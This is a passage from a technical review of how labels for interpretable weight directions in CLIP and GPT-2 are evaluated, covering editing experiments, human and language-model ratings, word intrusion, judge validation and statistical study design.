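This is the strongest evidence for SITH's labels from the editing experiments. Removing directions chosen only by their labels improved worst-group accuracy by almost 23 points, while random deletions made it slightly worse. That difference would be very unlikely if the labels were unrelated to what the directions do.

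The result is weaker evidence that the labels are precise. Deleting whole heads gave about 90% of the same improvement, so much of SITH's success may come from finding the right heads. Some heads specialise in places, and nearly all of their directions would get a label about some kind of location. If the labels within such a head were shuffled, the edit would still delete most of the same directions. The random control doesn't address this, because it draws directions from all the heads. A better control would delete the same number of random directions from each head as the edit did.

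The edit also needs only a rough label. "Ocean beach" and "wedding hall" lead to the same decision, so the experiment can't show which one a direction stands for.

### Small gains in classification

In the second experiment, Gentile and colleagues adjusted singular values to suit a classification task. The attributes that COMP had extracted from the class names served as the list of concepts relevant to the task, and each singular vector received a relevance score. If its label contains concepts $\gamma_k$ with weights $w_k$, the score is

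$$R = \sum_k w_k \max_{j}\,\text{sim}(\gamma_k,\gamma_j)$$

where $\gamma_j$ runs over the task's concepts. The new singular value is the old one multiplied by $R + \tau$ or by 0.8, whichever is larger, with $\tau$ a constant that determines how relevant a direction must be before the edit strengthens it.

Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random scaling factors lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The gains are consistent but small. On the standard aircraft test set of 3,333 images, 0.3 points is ten images.

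The gain may also have a cause unrelated to the task. The score adds up the label's weights, so it tends to be higher for directions that the label reconstructs well. The weights add up to 0.91 for the "red" direction discussed earlier and 0.49 for the Californian coast. If every concept in both labels had a similarity of 0.6 to the nearest task concept, "red" would score 0.55 and the coast 0.29, although both would be equally relevant. The edit may therefore strengthen directions that are easy to put into words, which might help with classification in general. Random scaling factors can't rule this out, but scaling the model for aircraft and testing it on flowers could. If flower classification improved as much as it did with flower concepts, relevance to the task would not explain the gain.

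### The edit against unsafe content

In the third experiment, Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP less responsive to unsafe content. GPT-5-mini again rated the labels. The researchers set the singular value to zero for labels rated 4 or 5 and to −1 for labels rated 3. They intended the negative value to push the image's representation away from unsafe content.

Oddly, the directions with the weaker link to unsafe content get the more drastic edit. The value of −1 also doesn't depend on a direction's original strength, so a direction with a singular value of 0.2 would become five times as strong in reverse. The reversal pushes away from the label only when the head was adding the labelled direction; if the head was subtracting it, the edited head adds it.

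The test uses ViSU, a dataset of captioned images in which each unsafe image and caption has a safe counterpart. The model should find the safe item that matches a query, even if the query is unsafe. The score is the percentage of queries for which that item is among the top ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained specifically for this purpose, starting from a different original model.

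| Query | Original CLIP | Edited with SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Gentile and colleagues report improved retrieval accuracy, "particularly when handling unsafe queries". But the improvement was 0.2 points for unsafe text and 1.5 points for unsafe images, compared with gaps to Safe-CLIP of 17 and 23 points. They also note that the edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the original model does so by nearly the same margin, so this advantage doesn't come from the edit.

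This experiment has no random control, which matters more here than on Waterbirds because the changes are smaller. The slightly larger gain for image queries would make sense if the labels were partly right. The edit affects only the image encoder, so it may remove some of the unsafe content from an image query before the search begins, but it leaves text queries unchanged.

The near-failure doesn't show that the "unsafe" labels are wrong. Earlier layers and the MLPs, which the edit didn't change, may supply the same information, much as other parts of GPT-2 could still promote "fire". Or the directions might encode something that accompanies unsafe content, such as bare skin, but not what makes it unsafe. Deleting the directions one by one and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising what each label names would help separate these possibilities.

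### From a bulk edit to a single label

A bulk edit can succeed even when many of the labels are wrong, because the change in accuracy reflects only the combined effect of all the deletions. On Waterbirds, deleting random directions lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Suppose that half of the directions deleted for their labels were unrelated to backgrounds, and that deleting them did about as much harm as deleting random ones. That half would have lowered accuracy by about 0.75 points, and the correctly labelled half would have had to add about 10 points to produce the observed gain of 9.2.

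Deleting each direction separately would be more informative, but most of the effects would probably be too small to measure. A compromise is to delete many random subsets of the chosen directions and use regression to estimate each direction's contribution. This assumes that the effects roughly add up, which may not hold if some directions are redundant. If two directions have the same function, deleting either one alone has little effect, but deleting both has a large effect. The regression could include terms for such pairs, but this would require many more runs.

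For a single label, deleting a control direction needs to change the stream as much as deleting the labelled one does. Matching singular values is a reasonable start, since removing a strong direction could do more damage than removing a weak one whatever their labels, but it isn't enough. If one direction has a singular value of 5 and a typical dot product of 0.2 with the input, and another has 1 for both, the head typically writes a vector of length 1 along each. Matching the average of $c_i^2$, the squared amount that the head writes along each direction, would treat them as equal. This requires running the model on data, so the test would not be data-free even if the labels are.

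The number of controls also matters. Even if a label meant nothing, its direction would have a larger effect than all five matched controls one time in six. With 99 controls, that would happen one time in 100.

As another control, researchers could shuffle the labels among the directions of each head, have the same language model choose directions from the shuffled labels, and repeat the edit. This keeps the wording, the language model's tendencies and the number of directions chosen per head almost the same. If the edit worked nearly as well on Waterbirds with shuffled labels, the original labels would be right about heads but not about individual directions.

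Tests should also measure concepts that the label does not name. Deleting "background" directions should make CLIP worse at telling a beach from a forest but no worse at telling a gull from a sparrow. Gentile and colleagues measured only bird classification, so they can't rule out that the edit helped in some other way, such as by removing a bias towards one of the two classes. The test material should also come from outside the labelling method. In CLIP's last layer, deleting a direction because it lies close to the text embedding of "red" will almost inevitably change how similar images are to the word "red". Sorting photographs of red and green apples would be a fairer test, because it depends on what the model can still do with colour.

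## Ratings by people and by language models

In many of the tests described so far, a person or a language model assesses a label. The assessment measures different things depending on what the rater can see. A rater who sees only the label can judge only its coherence. Using the label to predict which inputs activate a component is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the model's activations determine the right answer. This task also avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement, since raters only apply the label and don't have to decide whether it is true.

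Feldhus and Kopf found that researchers have asked people to judge whether a description is plausible and readable, to name a component's concepts themselves, and to check whether a feature's effect on the output matches its description. Such studies are less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related fields. Feldhus and Kopf suggest this is because describing a component with several functions is hard and costly, and because researchers in the field mostly write explanations for experts.

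### Hand labelling and GPT-3

In the 2022 study of GPT-2's singular vectors, the researchers first rated directions themselves. They took 40 singular directions from the reading matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP layers, 960 in all, and marked each direction's list of top tokens as interpretable or not. This took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds per direction. A direction counted as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, or 11 to 12 tokens in a list of 15. They admitted that this threshold was subjective. They rejected lists that clearly mixed several themes, and usually rejected those they were unsure about.

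By this standard, later layers had more interpretable directions than earlier ones. Within a layer, the first singular direction was usually uninterpretable, the middle directions were interpretable most often, and the last ones less often. Every list came from the trained model, so these ratings have no baseline.

Rating 50 directions for every attention head in GPT-2 medium at the same speed would have taken more than 100 hours, so the researchers used GPT-3. They showed it several token lists with correct answers, then a new list, and asked it to name its theme or answer that there was none.

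GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. It invented themes for meaningless lists when too many of the examples had themes, and rejected nearly every list when too many had none. An example about fire could lead it to label unrelated lists as being about fire. Adding an example sometimes made the answers much worse. The researchers settled on mostly meaningless lists as examples and added a verifier, a second prompt that asked GPT-3 whether a proposed theme fitted the list. They counted a direction as interpretable only if the first prompt produced a theme and the verifier accepted it. The verifier rejected many invented themes but also some sensible ones.

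The researchers had no correct answers to check against, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's verdict to their own. Some of the examples in their prompts were also doubtful. In one, they labeled a list of 15 common words and punctuation marks as mostly prepositions, although only 5 were. In the verifier's examples, they marked a list containing "balloon", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" as having no theme, although about ten of its 15 entries related to flight or air.

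GPT-3 rated the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. Its ratings matched the hand ratings in showing that later layers were more interpretable, but they didn't show the same pattern within a layer. GPT-3 rated 70–80% of directions as interpretable at every position, including the first. The researchers called this a major inconsistency. The preposition example in the prompt may explain part of it, because the first direction often yields a similar list of common words. People had marked those lists as uninterpretable, while the prompt led GPT-3 to give them a theme.

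This method is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced a simulation test that replaced the question of whether a list has a theme with a test of whether an explanation predicts activations. Few explanations did well on it. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher. Current labelling methods use much stronger models than GPT-3. These models may be less easily swayed by a few examples, but using them doesn't make up for a missing baseline.

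### Annotators and random vectors

Earlier in 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had published a more careful study with people, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They examined the writing vectors of MLP neurons, which they call value vectors. They sampled ten per layer from two language models, taking 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text.

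The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing. For each vector, they looked at the 30 tokens with the highest scores in its vocabulary projection and described every pattern shared by at least four of them. They then classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM, names. At an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, all 280 would have taken about 40 hours. Each vector took more than 20 times as long as a direction in the singular-vector study.

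Four tokens out of 30 is a low threshold, and some vectors will meet it by chance. Geva and colleagues therefore also had ten random vectors annotated, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real vectors. The table gives the share of top tokens that belonged to a pattern.

| Vectors | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

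The value vectors had more than twice as many tokens in patterns as the random ones, but a good share of the patterns could be accidental. The kinds of patterns that could be accidental depend on the model. In WikiLM's random vectors, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns, only names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens belonged to semantic patterns, compared with 4% for random vectors. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves about 12% for syntactic patterns in both cases, so the value vectors' advantage came almost entirely from semantic patterns. A label such as "drinks" on a GPT-2 neuron therefore has better support than one such as "relative pronouns", even if both token lists look equally coherent. The baseline is rough, however, because ten random vectors with an average of half a pattern each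 contain only about five patterns.

Geva and colleagues think they underestimated how many concepts the vectors contain, because the task is hard. Many tokens are rare words or fragments, and recognizing some patterns requires specialist knowledge, such as a list of European villages near rivers. More knowledgeable annotators might well find more patterns, but they would probably find more in the random vectors too.

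People have also rated labels made from the weights of attention heads. In 2025, Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva introduced MAPS, which projects a head's weights into a table of token pairs and measures how well the head implements a relation such as country to capital. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the heads and, according to Feldhus and Kopf, people then judged whether the descriptions were plausible.

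### Finding the intruder

One reader of the singular-vector study noticed that its tables of tokens looked like the output of a topic model, a program that sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into themed lists, and suggested borrowing the methods researchers use to evaluate such lists. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes two of them, direct rating (usually on a three-point scale) and word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009.

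*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes a version in which a person sees six words and picks the odd one out. Five are the most frequent words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is rare in that topic but frequent in another, so people can't find it just by looking for an unusual word. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) defines the score, called model precision, as the share of annotators who find the intruder.

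Unlike a direct rating, this test has answers that can be wrong, which is an advantage. A lenient rater can give every list full marks, but someone who sees no theme in this test has to guess and will be right only one time in six. After the same correction for guessing as in ROTATE's matching test, a precision of 50% means about 40% of people saw the theme.

Chang and colleagues used the task in large user studies and found that topics were less coherent in models that assigned a higher likelihood to the text. Labels on weight directions involve a similar conflict between coherence and closeness to the original vector.

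Word intrusion, in which raters pick the word that doesn't belong, would suit weight directions well because raters don't have to name the theme. One direction in CLIP's head for letters has the label "mcos", "msfc", "mvcs", "mcls" and "µcs". If "dioxin" were added as a sixth word, most people would pick it without knowing what any of the abbreviations stood for.

The choice of intruder determines how hard the task is. If the label is "red", "metro stations" would be easy to spot, while "royal purple", from another direction in the same head, would test whether the label is specific to one colour. A high score can also be trivial. One of ROTATE's channels has the top tokens "ride", "Ride", "riding", "rides" and "ridden". An intruder would be easy to spot there, but the list shows only that the channel acts on forms of one word, not that it represents a broader concept such as travel.

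*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that word intrusion is still often used, mostly on general text collections, and that the cost of annotators limits its use. The paper also introduces topic word mixing, in which people have to identify word sets that combine two topics. This task could test the worry that SVD merges two of a model's features into one direction. If people rated the token list of a single direction as mixed about as often as a list assembled from two directions, the single direction would probably need more than one label.

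### Predicting which image activates a unit

Both these tasks measure coherence, because the raters see only words. Studies of vision models come closer to measuring faithfulness by having people predict a unit's activity. Typically, a participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it. The participant then chooses which of two new images will activate the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

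*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared models that differed in size, training data, architecture and training method, using extensive experiments with people. None of these differences seemed to make individual units easier to understand. Similarly, GPT-3 rated about the same share of singular directions as interpretable in all three sizes of GPT-2. Neither result covers current models, but they give no reason to expect that labels for a larger model will need less testing.

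The vision study assumed that features correspond to individual units, though it notes that networks may encode them in other ways. The same experiment could use singular vectors instead of units, with an image's activation defined as how much the head writes along the vector.

One could turn this into a test of labels by giving participants the label instead of the example images. If people predicted the unit's activity correctly 85% of the time from the images but only 65% of the time from the label, the label would be missing much of the information in the images. A third group should get the label of another direction in the same head. This group might well score above 50%, because people given the label "purple" for a direction that is actually for red could still infer that colour matters.

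### SITH's coherence rating

GPT-5-mini, a language model, assigns SITH's "interpretability" score. Gentile and colleagues gave it the concepts in a label along with their weights, and told it to pay more attention to those with larger weights. It had to name the theme in one to five words, or answer "none", and rate the set from 1 to 5. It did not see the direction or any images. The paper's supplement includes the prompts but no section comparing the scores with people's ratings.

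The judge's prompt contains three worked examples, two rated 5 and one rated 1. The scores in between have only short definitions, such as "mostly coherent with minor outliers" for a 4. One of the examples rated 5 is a set of red things, including a poppy and a Ferrari, so a label can get the top score for a shared property rather than a shared subject.

The instructions given to raters can affect the score of a label like "father and daughter", "two children", "both periodicals", "both cities in california" and "two pennies worth", which comes from a head related to people. Gentile and colleagues summarise it as "two (people)". A rater looking for a common subject would find families, magazines, cities and money, and might give it a 2. A rater who accepts abstract properties would notice that every phrase refers to two things, and might give it a 5. Neither would be wrong, so an average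 score means little unless the reader knows what instructions the raters had.

GPT-5-mini also has a larger vocabulary than most readers. The label for "light green" includes "variscite", and the one for "orange" includes "padparadscha sapphire". Many people wouldn't recognize these minerals or see how they fit the theme, so GPT-5-mini's scores may overstate how readable the labels are. Having people rate a few hundred of the same labels would show by how much.

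A bigger problem is that COMP's bonus rewards coherence, the quality being rated, and may be large enough to produce a coherent label even when the direction means nothing. Suppose the direction is random and the best match in the pool has a similarity of 0.18, as in the earlier estimate for evenly spread concepts. After COMP chooses that concept, the best unrelated candidate will also score about 0.18. A near-synonym with a similarity of 0.7 to the first concept gets 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 from the bonus alone, so COMP chooses it instead.

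With only the bonus, the near-synonym would get a weight of zero and drop out of the label. But ConceptNet often has many near-synonyms, and one that happened to match the direction slightly would get a small positive weight and stay in. The label would then be a set of related phrases with low weights. The low weights might not lower the judge's rating, because the judge is instructed to use them only to compare concepts within a label. Running COMP on random directions and having GPT-5-mini rate the resulting labels would show how much of the coherence comes from CLIP and how much from the algorithm.

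The instructions for SITH's image test are more lenient still. Gentile and colleagues told the judge to count symbolic and metaphorical links between the pictures and the label, and to "be imaginative". The researchers who used GPT-3 instead chose mostly negative examples to stop it from inventing themes. A stronger model can find more links between any four pictures and any five phrases, so the leniency of the instructions probably matters more now than it did with GPT-3.

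### Checking ROTATE's judges against people

Avrahamy and colleagues compared their language-model judges with people. They used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for the five-way matching test and Gemini-3-Flash for the pairwise comparison of neuron descriptions. For each task, three graduate students worked through 50 instances under the same rules as the judge. In the pairwise task, they saw the descriptions in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one.

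To decide whether the judges were good enough, Avrahamy and colleagues used the alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published in 2025. The test determines whether a language model could stand in for one member of a group of annotators:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each instance, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person set aside.
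3. Give the judge a point if its count is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. Test whether the judge's share of points is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

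The margin allows a language-model judge to do slightly worse than a person, because the judge is cheaper and may still be worth using. Avrahamy and colleagues set the margin to 0.15, a value meant for skilled annotators, and both judges passed.

| Task | Judge's share of points | People's share of points | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five descriptions | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 3 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.897 | 0.885 | 3 of 3 |

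The 0.89 is the share of instances on which the judge did at least as well as the person, not the rate at which the judge agreed with the annotators. Ties count for both sides, so the judge's share and the person's share add up to one plus the proportion of ties. In the matching task, the judge and the person tied on 70% of instances, the judge did better on 19% and the person did better on 11%. In the pairwise task, they tied on 78%, and the rest were split almost evenly.

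With only two options, ties are common even if the judge and all three annotators choose at random. Half the time, the two remaining annotators disagree with each other, so the judge and the person set aside each agree with exactly one of them and tie. The other half of the time, the two remaining annotators agree, and the person beats the judge one time in four. The person therefore wins one instance in eight. The judge wins or ties the rest, so its share of points is 0.875, and by symmetry the person's share is the same.

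The reported shares of 0.897 and 0.885 are barely higher than that. They are also close to the 0.89 expected if all four raters independently picked the better description about 80% of the time. With 50 instances, these figures can't distinguish the two cases. Because of the margin, the coin-tossing judge would pass the test against any given coin-tossing annotator about two times in three, before any correction for running three tests.

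It seems unlikely that the annotators were guessing. But the test compares the judge with people, so how informative it is depends on how consistent those people are, and Avrahamy and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. The matching task gives better evidence, because guessing among five options would produce shares of only about 0.78. Every instance also has a correct answer, so it would be useful to know how accurate the annotators were. If they also found the right description only about half the time, the problem would be with the descriptions or the task rather than the judge.

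Even perfect agreement between the language model judge and people would show only that the judge applies the instructions as people do. The instructions for the pairwise task favoured descriptions with many themes, so people who followed them would also have chosen those descriptions.

The choice of models could also have affected the comparison. Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote ROTATE's neuron descriptions and judged which way of merging the channels was best, and a newer Gemini model judged the final comparison. If the two models tend to favor similar descriptions, ROTATE's had an advantage over the published MaxAct++ descriptions, which came from a different pipeline.

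This concern doesn't apply to MaxAct+VocabProj, the baseline that combines activating texts with vocabulary projection, because Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote those descriptions too. But for negative activations, the version of this baseline that used activating texts alone had the highest win rate, 61.8%. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the version that added vocabulary tokens, which won 47.1% of its comparisons, because it gave the baseline more information. This preliminary round covered only 20 neurons, so the difference may be noise. Running a second judge from another company on the same pairs would be an easy way to check both concerns.

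### Designing a study

A study of labels on weight directions could combine the best parts of these experiments. For SITH, it might go like this:

1. Sample singular directions from many heads, and add an equal number of random directions from the spaces that the same heads write into. Label them all with the same software.
2. For each direction, find an image that strongly activates it and a similar one that doesn't, using a collection that played no part in making the labels.
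3. Show raters the label and both images, without telling them which directions are random, and ask which image activates the direction more.
4. Repeat some trials with labels swapped between directions of the same head.

Because the raters have to choose, they can't be lenient. The random directions and swapped labels provide the controls that SITH's image test lacked. If the raters also see each label on its own and say whether it has a theme, the random directions give a false-alarm rate. Suppose they find a theme in 75% of real labels and 40% of random ones. If accidental themes are equally common in both groups, only about 58% of the real directions have a theme that isn't accidental, since

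$$\frac{0.75-0.40}{1-0.40} \approx 0.58$$

Several people should rate each item, so that the study can report how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters each call 75% of directions interpretable, they will agree on 62.5% of them by chance alone. Actual agreement of 70% sounds respectable but gives a kappa of only 0.2. The same reasoning applies to a person and a language model. In the GPT-2 study, people and GPT-3 rated 720 of the same directions, enough to compare their verdicts one by one, but the researchers compared only the overall trends.

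The number of trials determines how precise the result is. Suppose raters choose among five labels, so that guessing gives 20%, and get 49 out of 100 right. The usual 95% interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ trials is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.49 \pm 0.10$$

or roughly 39% to 59%. This clearly excludes guessing, but leaves a lot of room about how good the labels are. If raters who don't recognise the right label guess, they recognised it in somewhere between 24% and 48% of trials.

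Even this interval is correct only if the trials are independent. If the 100 trials came from only ten directions, with ten trials each, then one very easy direction would add ten right answers. Dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ corrects for this, where $m$ is the number of trials per direction and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials on the same direction. With $m$ = 10 and $\rho$ = 0.3, the 100 trials are equivalent to only 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 30% and 68%. Using more directions with fewer trials each is therefore better than testing a few directions thoroughly.

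Detecting a difference between two groups takes more trials than showing that one group beats chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a difference between 49% for real directions and 35% for random ones, a study needs about 190 trials in each group. With three raters who each spend half a minute per trial, 400 trials would take about ten hours of work, a quarter of the time the annotations of value vectors must have taken. The same trials could then be used to validate a language model as a judge for the thousands of directions that people will never look at.
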